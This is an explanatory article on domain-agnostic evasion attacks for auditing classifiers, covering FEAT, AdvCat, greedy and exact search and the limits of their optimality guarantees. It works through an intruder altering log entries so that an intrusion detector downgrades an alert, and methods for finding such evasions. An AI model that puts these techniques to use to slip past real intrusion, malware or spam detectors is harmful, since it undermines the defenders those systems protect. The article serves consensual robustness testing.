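# Domain-agnostic adversarial attacks and attack-as-a-service for auditing classifiers

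## Why test a classifier by attacking it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, usually after training on labelled examples. Classifiers can flag network intrusions, malware, fake news or signs of disease. A classifier is trust-critical if its errors have serious consequences. An evasion attack deliberately alters an input so that a trained classifier puts it in the wrong class. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

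Many methods for finding adversarial examples rely on knowledge of the subject, such as which words are synonyms or which parts of a program can change without breaking it. A domain-agnostic attack searches without it. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called FEAT. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022), from an overlapping group, describes a testing service designed around three other domain-agnostic attacks. Both groups wanted an outside party to be able to attack an organisation's classifier, with the organisation's consent, and report how it fails.

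### An intrusion detector and an altered log

One of the datasets that Bao and colleagues used came from a security vendor's intrusion prevention system, which watches a network and logs suspicious events. Each record is a sequence of 20 log entries, and each entry is one of 1,103 possible events. The classifier assigns the whole sequence to one of three threat levels: common, intermediate or urgent.

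Each entry is a categorical feature, an input field that takes one of a fixed set of values with no order among them. A failed login and a port scan might have the codes 511 and 512, but the codes are only names, so 512 is no closer to 511 than to 3. A common way to attack an image classifier is to change the brightness of many pixels slightly, each in the direction that raises the error most. A categorical feature can't be changed slightly in this way.

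The classifier returns a class and a confidence score for every class. Suppose an intruder's session is urgent, and the scores are 0.80 for urgent, 0.15 for intermediate and 0.05 for common (made-up numbers). The margin is the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the correct one, so here it is 0.15 − 0.80 = −0.65. An attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero or more. The intruder, who has enough access to tamper with the system's logs, swaps two of the 20 entries for other events, and the scores move to 0.44, 0.49 and 0.07. The margin is now +0.05, so the alert goes out as intermediate, although the intrusion is the same.

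### Access and budget

How hard it is to find those two swaps depends on what the attacker can learn about the classifier. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by this knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how the scores respond to a change. A black-box attacker can only send queries, where one query means sending the classifier an input and receiving its answer. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST treats black-box attacks as the most practical kind and white-box attacks as a test against the worst case.

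A black-box attacker may get confidence scores or only the predicted class, which is called label-only access. Label-only access is much harder to work with. If one swap lowers the score for "urgent" from 0.80 to 0.60, an attacker with scores can tell that the swap helped, but an attacker with label-only access sees "urgent" both before and after it.

The other limit is on how much the attacker may change. For categorical data, this perturbation budget is usually the maximum number of features that may differ between the original input and the altered one. On the intrusion data, Bao and colleagues allowed five changes in a sequence of 20. Counting changes is crude because it treats swapping one routine login for another the same as removing the single entry that records the break-in. Image researchers can at least require that a person not notice the alteration, but log sequences have no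 obvious equivalent. The limit therefore has to come mainly from a second notion, the feasible set, which contains the altered inputs that could exist in the real world and still serve the attacker's purpose.

For a fixed budget and feasible set, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no allowed alteration can make the classifier get wrong. An attack gives only an upper bound on it, because each success proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failure may mean either that the input is safe or that the search was poor. If 30 out of 100 inputs survive an attack, robust accuracy on those 100 inputs is at most 30 per cent, and it could be zero.

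### Measuring security by simulated attack

In ordinary testing, a developer holds back part of the labelled data, trains the classifier on the rest and counts its errors on the held-back part. More careful methods, such as cross-validation, repeat this with different splits of the same data. All of them assume that the data the classifier receives in use will follow the same distribution as the data in hand. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) pointed out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in April 2014, that an adversary breaks this stationarity assumption on purpose. An accuracy of 99 per cent means that errors are rare among inputs that nobody has chosen to fool the classifier. An intruder can search for a sequence that the classifier gets wrong, and needs only one, even if such sequences are one in a million.

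Researchers had been attacking classifiers for about a decade by then. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace the field to work on evading spam filters in the mid-2000s, although it is widely believed to have begun with image classifiers in 2014. But most of the early attacks were each designed for a single application and a single classifier. Biggio and colleagues supplied a procedure in which the designer first writes down a model of the adversary's goal, knowledge (of the training data, the features, the algorithm, the parameters and the classifier's outputs) and capability (which inputs and features the adversary can alter, and how far). The designer then derives the best attack from that model, applies it to the test data and measures performance again in the usual way. This happens before deployment, so the designer does not have to wait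 for real attackers to find the weak points.

Their spam experiment shows that attacking classifiers can reveal differences that ordinary testing misses. They took the first 20,000 emails of a public collection in date order, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They compared eight filters, made from two kinds of linear classifier and four vocabularies of between 1,000 and 20,000 words. On ordinary mail, the eight performed very similarly. Then they simulated a spammer who knew every word's weight and could insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words per message. As that limit rose, every filter got worse, and by 30 to 50 words (depending on the filter) all the spam got through. But the filters declined at very different rates, and a logistic regression with the 20,000-word vocabulary clearly did best at every limit.

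The best attack on a linear spam filter is easy to find because the filter adds up one weight per word. The spammer goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, adding innocent ones and disguising suspicious ones, until the budget runs out. With a neural network, the effect of one swap can depend on all the others, so the spammer can't rely on this method.

A second experiment concerned a login system that combines face and fingerprint recognition, which many people assumed to be safer than either alone. At a setting where ordinary testing gave an impostor a 0.1 per cent chance of acceptance, a simulated fake face raised the chance to 10 per cent and a simulated fake fingerprint to about 70 per cent. The simulation assumed perfect fakes, however: it simply gave the impostor the genuine user's matching score. Biggio and colleagues conceded that this may be too pessimistic.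 Any simulated attack has this weakness when its alterations are easier to make on paper than in the world. (Their third experiment, on an intrusion detector, involved tampering with the training data, which is poisoning rather than evasion. There too the setting that looked slightly better in ordinary testing was the fragile one.)

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which describes work that NIST dates to 2013, extended the approach beyond linear classifiers. The attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score to find how to change each feature so that the input looks less malicious. It then takes small steps in that direction, staying within a maximum distance of the original. The researchers simulated one attacker with perfect knowledge and another who had to train a substitute classifier on similar data and attack that instead.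 They found that detectors of malware hidden in PDF files were easy to evade. They also ran into the difficulty with discrete features, because the gradient's path leads through points that correspond to no real input and the attacker has to look for a nearby point that does. The attacker also needs domain knowledge that the gradient does not provide. For example, they noted that an attacker can add content to a PDF but cannot feasibly remove it.

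Real attackers may not behave like simulated ones. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation. A simulated attack is therefore better treated as a test of the worst case than as a forecast of the attacks a classifier will face.

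### The missing protocol

The 2014 paper acknowledges that its framework offers only high-level guidelines for simulating attacks, because it is general rather than tied to a particular application. Anyone who wants a detailed attack has to add the application's constraints, so the attack itself still had to be designed by hand.

By 2018 researchers had effective attacks on discrete data. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, reduced a character-based text classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing by changing five characters. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) came closer to a general method. It treats every valid transformation of an input as a step in a weighted graph, and an attack as a search for a low-weight path to a misclassified input. If the attacker has white-box knowledge, the search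 can provably find the lowest-weight path. But someone still has to specify the valid transformations for each domain, such as Twitter bots or web traffic.

Bao and colleagues objected to this remaining hand work in the introduction to their paper, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in June 2023. They argued that nobody could easily offer "attack-as-a-service" for trust-critical applications while the field had no "principled and domain-agnostic adversarial attack protocol". They gave two reasons. First, threats differ greatly between attack techniques and between IT systems, so encoding the rules for each kind of intrusion takes an expensive case-by-case investigation. Second, nobody can write rules for zero-day attacks, which are unknown to analysts when they arrive.

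The first reason is plausible, though the paper does not quantify the effort of writing rules. The second is weaker than it looks, because a new intrusion must leave certain log entries behind even if nobody understands it well enough to write down which ones. A search without that rule will propose sequences that the intrusion could never produce, and the analyst has no way to pick these out. NIST notes more generally that adversarial examples in cybersecurity must respect the constraints of the application, and that attacks carried over from continuous data tend to produce infeasible ones. So the argument supports a search that can run without domain rules, but it does not show that the results mean much without them. Orsini and colleagues allow for this by letting the user add domain rules as an optional plug-in.

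Orsini and colleagues repeat the sentence about the missing protocol almost word for word, replacing "adversarial attack" with "robustness assessment", and call their version Robustness Assessment-as-a-Service. They add that the owner, the organisation that runs the classifier, has intellectual property to protect and will not want to hand the model over to the assessor, the party that attacks it on the owner's behalf. "Attack-as-a-service" is also a name for criminal services that attack other people's systems for hire, but here it refers to tests the owner has agreed to.

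### What such a service needs

Put together, the two papers' arguments amount to five requirements.

- The search must work without knowing what any feature means. In AdvCat the owner replaces every value with an integer before sharing test data, so the assessor receives event 512 and never learns that it was a port scan.
- The assessor must manage without the model's internals. FEAT itself falls short here, since it uses gradients to decide which features to try. AdvCat needs only the predicted class and its confidence.
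- The number of queries must be affordable. The 20-entry log sequence has about 22,000 variants with one entry swapped and about 231 million with two. On a set of malware reports, the greedy search that Bao and colleagues used as a baseline averaged 213,256 queries per successful attack. At ten queries a second, that is about six hours for one input.
- The search needs some guarantee of quality. An assessor who searches badly finds few adversarial examples, and the classifier comes out looking robust. This has happened often enough in research: NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then fell to stronger attacks.
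- The owner must be able to use the report. AdvCat's reports give the change in accuracy and related measures under attack, along with the queries and running time spent. Tekeste and colleagues recommend publishing ordinary and robust accuracy under equal budgets, and stating the limits on queries and computation. An owner who means to fix the classifier will also want to know which log entries did the damage. The assessor, having only integer codes, can list them but cannot explain them, and the owner has to translate them back.

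## The attack as a search over categories

An assessor attacking the 20-entry log sequence has to choose which entries to replace and which events to replace them with. Bao's and Orsini's groups both took their formulation of this problem from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020).

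An input has n features, and each feature takes one of m values. For every feature i and value j, the indicator b(i, j) equals 1 if feature i has value j and 0 otherwise. The log sequence has n = 20 and m = 1,103, so it has 22,060 indicators, of which 20 equal 1. The classifier represents each value by an embedding, which is a fixed list of numbers.

An alteration changes some of the indicators:

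- A substitution turns a feature's current indicator from 1 to 0 and another one from 0 to 1, so that event 511 goes out and event 512 comes in.
- A deletion turns the current indicator to 0 and puts nothing in its place.
- An insertion gives a value to a feature that had none. In the health records that Bao and colleagues used, for example, a patient with fewer than 200 visits has empty slots.

Write b for the original indicators, b̂ for the altered ones, diff(b, b̂) for the set of features on which they differ, M for the margin and ε for the perturbation budget. The attacker's problem is then to

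maximise M(b̂) subject to |diff(b, b̂)| ≤ ε,

and the attack succeeds if the maximum is zero or more. Orsini and colleagues write this as one maximisation inside another: the outer one runs over sets of features and the inner one over the values to give them.

Bao and colleagues' formal definition maximises the confidence in a wrong class, without subtracting the confidence in the correct one. With two classes this makes no difference, but with three it can. Suppose the correct class is urgent, and one alteration gives 0.46 for urgent, 0.44 for intermediate and 0.10 for common, while another gives 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. The first has the higher confidence in a wrong class (0.44 against 0.38), but only the second evades. The margin, which subtracts the confidence in the correct class, ranks the second higher.

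An attacker can also search for the smallest number of changes that evades the classifier. If that number is five or fewer, the input is vulnerable at a budget of five. The exact methods described below solve this minimization problem.

### Why pixel gradients do not carry over

The gradient of a classifier's score gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. If a pixel's brightness goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the result is still an image, and the step is small enough that the gradient gives a good estimate of the new score.

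An attacker cannot move from event 511 to event 512 in small steps. They can let the indicators take any value between 0 and 1 and calculate a slope for each, but these slopes describe what happens at, say, 0.99 of event 511 and 0.01 of event 512, which is not a log entry. A real swap takes one indicator all the way from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the slope may have changed completely by then. Wang and colleagues make the same point about text, where the gradient is a good approximation only close to the original embeddings and replacing a single word can already go too far. Embeddings also don't reliably put similar values close together, since two synonyms can lie far apart.

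An image attack that ignores the rules for categorical fields can produce invalid records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested HopSkipJumpAttack, a method designed for images, on data with a categorical field named State, encoded as one column per possible state. A valid record has a 1 in one of these columns and a 0 in the rest, but the attack produced values as high as 247,739.

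Gradients can still suggest which changes to try. *MUGEN* (2026), which alters graph data to make it useless for training, faces the same problem, because a step that helps when categories are treated as continuous may not help on the real, discrete input. It therefore uses the gradient only to rank the permitted changes, then tests the most promising ones exactly.

### Counting the alterations

There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 entries out of 20, and each chosen entry has 1,102 alternatives. The number of inputs that differ from the original in exactly five entries is therefore

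15,504 × 1,102⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

Trying them all would take about 80 billion years at ten queries a second, and still about 800 years at a billion queries a second.

The search space can be very large even when each feature has few possible values. The malware reports that Bao and colleagues used have 5,000 yes/no features, so each feature has only one alternative. With their budget of 14 changes, there are still about 7 × 10⁴⁰ ways to use the whole budget.

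One way to shrink the search is to try only some of the values. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes an attack on phishing detectors that draws its replacement values from other phishing examples. Such an attack cannot find an evasion that needs any other value.

Size alone doesn't make a search hard, however. A spam message also has an astronomical number of variants, but against a linear filter the spammer can find the best one by sorting the words by weight. The search becomes hard when the effect of one change depends on which other changes are made.

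### Four yes/no features

A small made-up example shows the difficulty. An input has four yes/no features, A to D, its margin is −0.6, and the budget is two changes. The possible alterations have these margins:

| One change | Margin | Two changes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | A and B | −0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | A and C | −0.25 |
| C | −0.5 | A and D | −0.3 |
| D | −0.6 | B and C | **+0.1** |
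| | | B and D | −0.5 |
| | | C and D | −0.5 |

Only changing B and C together evades the classifier. A is the best single change, raising the margin by 0.3, while B and C each raise it by 0.1. Changing B and C together raises it by 0.7, well above the 0.2 expected from adding their separate effects.

This can easily happen. Suppose either of two warning signs, B and C, is enough to trigger the classifier. Removing only one has little effect. An analyst who knew what the features meant might guess this, but a domain-agnostic attack has to discover it from the scores. A greedy search, which takes the best single change first and builds on it, would start with A.

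With ten possible alterations, the assessor can try them all and establish with certainty that the input is safe at a budget of one and vulnerable at a budget of two.

### What NP-hardness means here

Bao and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues both call the attack an "NP-hard knapsack problem", citing Wang and colleagues. The goal in a knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The comparison is a little misleading because every change has the same weight under this budget. If each change also had a fixed value, the attacker could simply take the most valuable ones, as the spammer does. The difficulty comes from interactions between changes, like the one between B and C.

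NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check. "Can five swaps make this classifier wrong?" is in NP because anyone given the five swaps can check them with one query. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows whether such methods exist. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls this question, known as P versus NP, the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

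There is a short proof that evasion is this hard for tree ensembles, an important kind of classifier. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total determines the class. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) shows that anyone who could always evade such a classifier quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

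The construction turns each clause into a small tree. The tree outputs 1 if the clause is true, and minus the total number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies all of them scores 13, and one that breaks any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score is the same as finding an assignment that satisfies every clause. The proof doesn't use a budget, so it is already hard to find any input in the other class, however different from the original.

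A related result applies to neural networks. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on poisoned memories in AI agents, proves that finding the fewest word-level edits that evade its kind of detector is NP-hard when the network is piecewise linear. The proof depends on the edits being discrete, and the paper does not claim that the continuous version of the problem is NP-hard.

These statements describe the worst case as problems grow. They don't show that any particular classifier is hard to evade, and Kantchelian and colleagues say that the ensembles people actually train may be easy to evade. They also give little information about how hard an attack is with a fixed budget. With five changes, the number of alterations grows no faster than the fifth power of n × m, so exhaustive search formally counts as "fast" even when it takes 80 billion years.

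NP-hardness also doesn't mean that a problem takes exponential time. Researchers often assumed that 3-SAT does, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI model, that disproves the hypothesis, and that the proof-checking program Lean verified OpenAI's proof. P versus NP remains open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the new algorithms don't make 3-SAT quicker to solve in practice.

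The hardness results concern an assessor who has a full description of the classifier. An assessor who can only send queries, and who assumes nothing about how the classifier behaves, can't rule out any input without trying it, because the last untried input might be the only one that evades. Proving that a log sequence is safe at a budget of five would then take all 2.5 × 10¹⁹ queries, even if every problem in NP had a fast solution.

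### Exact search on tree ensembles

Finding a good answer can be much easier than proving that no better one exists. Eurasia Review gives the example of finding the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, but it was proved to be the shortest only in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on one computer. An attack can succeed without such a proof, but concluding that an input is robust requires one.

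Exact methods get this proof by using the classifier's internals to rule out many alterations at once. In the four-feature example, suppose the internals imply that the margin can't rise above −0.2 as long as B stays the same. The method can then rule out the six of the ten alterations that leave B unchanged, without querying the classifier.

Kantchelian and colleagues do this for tree ensembles by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. Each question in the trees, such as "is feature 7 below 0.5?", gets a 0/1 variable, and each leaf gets another variable. The constraints ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf, that this leaf agrees with the answers on the path leading to it, and that the active leaves' values add up to a prediction of the wrong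 class. The program minimises the number of changed features, although the attacker can also weight features differently or use other measures of distance. A categorical feature with K values becomes K yes/no features, and one more equation ensures that exactly one of them is "yes".

A standard solver then divides the possibilities into branches and discards every branch that provably can't beat the best alteration found so far. If the solver finishes, it returns the smallest alteration that exists. The assessor needs the complete model, and every question in the trees must compare a single feature with a threshold. The program's size grows in proportion to the model's, but the solving time can grow much faster.

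The researchers tested the method on classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, so the features were pixels rather than categories. They used 100 images that every classifier got right. The tree ensembles made errors on at most 0.25 per cent of ordinary test images, but they were the easiest to evade by every measure of distance. The comparison is partly uneven because the researchers had no exact method for the neural network or for one of the other models. The approximate attacks they used on these two may have missed smaller alterations.

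They then trained a more robust ensemble by adding more than 11 million evading images to the training data over 1,000 rounds, with no loss of accuracy. The exact method was too slow for this model, and the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. The researchers instead reported the best alterations it had found after an hour. In those results, the new model withstood more changed pixels than any of the others. But an unfinished search can overstate, and not understate, the number of changes an attacker needs, so the model may be weaker than the results suggest. It was also easier to evade than the original ensemble under the three other measures of distance.

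An unfinished search of this kind can still be useful because the solver also keeps a lower bound on the answer. By June 2003, the researchers working on the Swedish route knew that no route could be more than 69 units shorter than Helsgaun's, which was 855,597 units long. Similarly, an assessor could report that evading a classifier takes at least four changes and at most nine.

### Cheapest paths to a misclassified input

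In *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues search the graph of valid transformations for the evasion with the lowest cost. The simplest exact method is uniform-cost search, which examines inputs in order of cost until it reaches one that the classifier gets wrong. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it may have to examine almost every input with a lower cost than the solution.

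To show how large the search can grow, the paper considers a toy detector of Twitter bots with two features, each of which the attacker can raise or lower by one. It bounds a 30-step search at 4³⁰ nodes, which would take 36 years at a nanosecond per node. But this bound counts different paths to the same account separately, such as raising one feature and then the other, or doing so in the opposite order. Fewer than 4,000 distinct accounts are within reach. The number of distinct accounts becomes unmanageable only when there are many features or many values.

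A* search is faster because it also estimates the remaining cost from each input to the goal. At each step, it selects the input with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first evading input it selects has the lowest cost of any evading input.

Kulynych and colleagues get such an estimate by treating the features as continuous. Every valid discrete input is also a point in the continuous space, so the nearest discrete evasion can't be closer than the nearest continuous one. The continuous version is unreliable for constructing an attack, but it works well as a lower bound. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance to the nearest continuous evasion exactly.

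The main experiment attacked a logistic regression that detects Twitter bots, trained on hand-labelled accounts from April 2016. The researchers divided numerical features, such as the number of replies, into ranges. Each step in the graph moved one feature to a neighbouring range or changed whether the account used one of six apps. For accounts that needed few changes, A* examined about as many nodes as uniform-cost search, but its advantage grew as the search got larger.

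The assessor can save more time by accepting a weaker guarantee. If A* multiplies its estimate by 5, the evasion it finds costs at most five times the minimum. In the experiment, this made the search about 100 times faster, and every evasion still had the minimum cost. With a factor of 1,000, the worst result cost only 1.5 times the minimum. Measuring these differences required running the exact search as well, which an assessor who needs the shortcut usually can't do.

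The guarantee covers only the hand-specified transformations in the graph, but these can have realistic costs. The longer version of the paper uses these costs to express robustness as the amount of money an attacker would have to spend.

The method would be much harder to apply to the intrusion logs. An account in the Twitter graph has at most two neighbours for each numerical feature, because the ranges are in order. Log events have no such order, so every sequence has 22,040 neighbours. The classifier that Bao and colleagues attacked was also an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, and there is no simple formula for its distance to the nearest evasion. A lower bound close to zero everywhere would be valid, but A* would then do almost the same work as uniform-cost search.

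## Greedy search and what its guarantee is worth

An assessor who can only query an LSTM cannot use the exact methods, but can still search greedily. One of AdvCat's three attacks is forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS), which Orsini and colleagues took from *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*. Their abstract calls AdvCat's assessment "provably optimal yet computationally highly efficient", which would be a remarkable result for an NP-hard problem.

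### One feature at a time

FSGS keeps a set S of features that it may alter. S starts empty, and each round goes as follows:

1. For each feature outside S, the search tries altering that feature together with every subset of S, including the empty one. It records the combination with the highest margin.
2. It compares these records and adds the feature with the best one to S.
3. If the best margin is zero or more, the attack has succeeded and the search stops. It also stops if the alteration exceeds the budget or the time runs out. Otherwise it starts another round.

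(The pseudocode applies the budget to the subset without the new feature. Taken literally, this allows one change too many, so the example below applies it to both together.)

FSGS treats S as a list of changes it may use and searches all the subsets of S each time, so it can drop an early choice that later turns out to be useless. A simpler greedy search would keep every change it had made. Searching the subsets also matters for the theory, which requires a quantity that never falls as S grows. The best margin over all subsets of S never falls, because a larger S only adds options, but the margin from making all the changes in S at once can fall.

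In the four-feature example, the budget is two and only changing B and C together evades the classifier. The first round picks A, which gives a margin of −0.3. The second round tries B, C and D, each alone or with A. The best result is −0.2, from A and B, so B joins S. The third round tries C and D, each alone, with A, or with B. Changing B and C gives +0.1, so the attack succeeds without changing A. A search that kept every change would have used its budget on A and B, and the assessor would have recorded the input as a survivor.

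By then FSGS has tried nine of the ten permitted alterations, so it saves almost nothing on a problem this small.

### The cost in queries

Suppose an input has n features with m values each, and count the rounds from t = 0. In round t, there are n − t features outside S, and S has 2ᵗ subsets. Orsini and colleagues therefore put the number of queries at the sum of (n − t) × m × 2ᵗ over all rounds. For a log sequence with 20 entries and 1,103 possible events, five rounds take

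(20 + 38 + 72 + 136 + 256) × 1,103 = 575,766 queries.

At ten queries a second, this is about 16 hours for one sequence, and the number of queries doubles every round. For the malware reports, with 5,000 yes/no features and a budget of 14, fourteen full rounds would take about 82 million queries.

An assessor can nearly halve the number of queries by storing the answers. Every round after the first retries the subsets that leave out the latest addition to S, which the search has already tried with the same candidates. Without these repeats, the five rounds take 298,913 queries.

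The formula also shows that the search takes a shortcut, because it counts m values for the new feature but only one for each feature already in S. Once the search has put event 511 in the third entry, it can later restore the original event there, but it can't try event 512. It would then miss an evasion that needs 512, even with all the right entries in S. The earlier version in *Attackability Characterization* avoids this by choosing among pairs of a feature and a value, so it can add 512 to S separately. Yes/no features don't have this problem because each has only one alternative value.

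### Sampling the features

Stochastic greedy search (SGS), another of AdvCat's attacks, draws r features at random in each round and applies the FSGS steps only to those. The query count becomes the sum of r × m × 2ᵗ over the rounds, so the number of queries still doubles from one round to the next. With r = 4, five rounds on a log sequence take 136,772 queries, about a quarter of the FSGS total.

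Random sampling can help by leaving out a misleading feature. In the four-feature example with r = 2, SGS has a one in three chance of finding B and C by the second round, a round earlier than FSGS, because its first sample may leave out A. But a sample can also leave out everything useful. If the best attack on a log sequence alters five particular entries, a random sample of four entries contains none of them 28 per cent of the time.

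### Diminishing returns

The theory behind greedy search is older than the study of adversarial examples and concerns set functions, which assign a number to every set of items. Here the items are features, and g(S) is the largest increase in the margin that an attacker can achieve by altering some or all of the features in S.

A set function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it. If X is part of Y, and x is in neither, then

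g(X with x) − g(X) ≥ g(Y with x) − g(Y).

Suppose the best k features would together raise the margin by G. With diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least G, so at least one of them contributes G/k or more. The greedy choice does at least as well, which leaves a gap of at most (1 − 1/k) × G. The same argument applies to the remaining gap in every later round, so after k rounds the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × G. This is less than G/e, or about 37 per cent of G, so greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible rise. Chen, Feldman and Karbasi (2017) recount in *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints* that Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in the 1970s, and that researchers found at about the same time that the ratio was the best possible.

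The four-feature example is not submodular, because changing C raises the margin by 0.1 on its own but by 0.6 after B has been changed. Chen and colleagues warn that algorithms designed for submodular functions can perform arbitrarily badly when a function departs even slightly from submodularity.

In 2011 Das and Kempe introduced a measure of this departure, the submodularity ratio γ. For a group of features, the ratio is the sum of their separate contributions divided by their joint contribution. For B and C, it is (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.29. The ratio for the whole problem is the smallest value for any group within the budget, including groups added to features that the search has already chosen. It can't be above 1, because a single feature's separate and joint contributions are the same. If γ is 1, the function is submodular, and if γ is between 0 and 1, the function is weakly submodular.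 Each greedy round then closes at least γ/k of the gap, and the guarantee falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − e^(−γ).

In the example, γ is at most 0.29, so FSGS is guaranteed at most 25 per cent of the best possible rise in the margin. After two rounds, it has raised the margin by 0.4 out of a possible 0.7, or 57 per cent. This is more than twice the guaranteed amount, but the classifier still labels the input correctly.

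### From text classifiers to smooth classifiers

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that attacks on two kinds of text classifier are submodular, so the 63 per cent guarantee applies. The first is a convolutional network, which scans a text through a short window of words. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that no output weight is negative, and that no permitted replacement lowers the response of any of the network's filters. The second is a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and updates an internal state. For this network, the proof requires the state to be a single number and the weights to be positive.

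The classifiers in their experiments did not meet these conditions. The LSTM had 512 internal units, and the convolutional network used dropout even while classifying, which switched off random parts of the network. Requiring positive weights can also make a classifier less accurate. When Wang and colleagues required them in an LSTM trained on the intrusion data, its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 88.7 per cent, though accuracy on health records barely changed.

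Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee that holds for ordinary networks. They started from a result by Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016) on choosing a few variables for a statistical model. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* shows that if the measure of fit is a concave function whose curvature always lies between m and M (here m is a curvature, not the number of values), then γ is at least m/M. But the proof depends on scaling each chosen variable's coefficient, which can be any number, by just the right amount, and an attacker can only replace a log entry entirely or leave it alone.

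Wang and colleagues extended the result to functions that aren't concave and gave a formula for a lower limit on γ for a recurrent network. The formula can't be correct as printed, because it grows with the square of the budget, while γ can't exceed 1. For example, if the slopes for the altered features add up to 1 in absolute value and the budget is ten, the formula gives a lower limit of at least 2.

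AdvCat's first theorem covers "smooth" classifiers. A classifier is smooth if its score is differentiable and never changes faster than some fixed rate (Lipschitz continuity), and if the error of a linear approximation from the gradient stays between two multiples of the squared distance. Orsini and colleagues state that attacks on such classifiers are weakly submodular, and give lower bounds for γ. Their second theorem uses γ to bound how far FSGS and SGS can fall short of the best attack. The paper contains no proof of either theorem.

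### What the theorem allows

The second theorem measures the margin from −1, its lowest possible value. If the best possible attack reaches a margin of exactly zero, just enough to flip the label, FSGS may stop at a margin as low as −e^(−γ), and SGS at one as low as −(1 − (1 + 1/γ)⁻²).

| γ | FSGS may stop at | SGS may stop at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.37 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.61 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.99 |

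All of these margins belong to inputs that the classifier still gets right, so the search can satisfy the theorem and miss an existing evasion.

The theorem's lower limits can even fall below the starting margin. The log sequence in the first section had a margin of −0.65 before any alteration. The limit for FSGS is lower than that if γ is below about 0.43, and the limit for SGS is lower at any γ, even when the problem is fully submodular.

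Elenberg and colleagues' version of the guarantee is more useful because it measures the rise from the actual starting point. For the same log sequence, with a best possible margin of zero, FSGS would reach at least −0.24 if γ is 1, and at least −0.59 if γ is 0.1. At either of these margins, the classifier still makes no mistake. This version can guarantee an evasion only if the best attack succeeds by a wide margin, which would be at least +0.38 if γ is 1. If γ is below 0.5, even the highest possible margin, +1, would not be enough.

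These figures assume that the search runs one round for each change the budget allows. AdvCat also has a time limit, 60 seconds per input for the intrusion data, which can stop it sooner. If a search with a budget of five changes stops after two rounds, the guarantee for a submodular problem falls from 63 to 33 per cent of the best possible rise, by Elenberg and colleagues' formula.

### Smoothness and the value of γ

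The guarantee is only as good as γ, so it matters whether smoothness keeps γ away from zero. It doesn't. Take a made-up classifier whose margin is

−0.6 + 0.7 × b × c,

where b is 1 if the attacker changes feature B and 0 if not, and c is the same for C. This function is about as smooth as a function can be. Changing B alone does nothing, and neither does changing C alone, but changing both gives +0.1. The separate contributions add up to zero, so γ is zero and the guarantee is 1 − e⁰ = 0. AdvCat's first theorem allows for this, since its lower limit for γ here is also zero. But it means that the theorem can't support the paper's claim of good approximation quality for any smooth classifier. Orsini and colleagues argue that most deep networks are Lipschitz continuous in practice, which may well be true, but a limit on how fast the score changes does not prevent two features from mattering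 only in combination.

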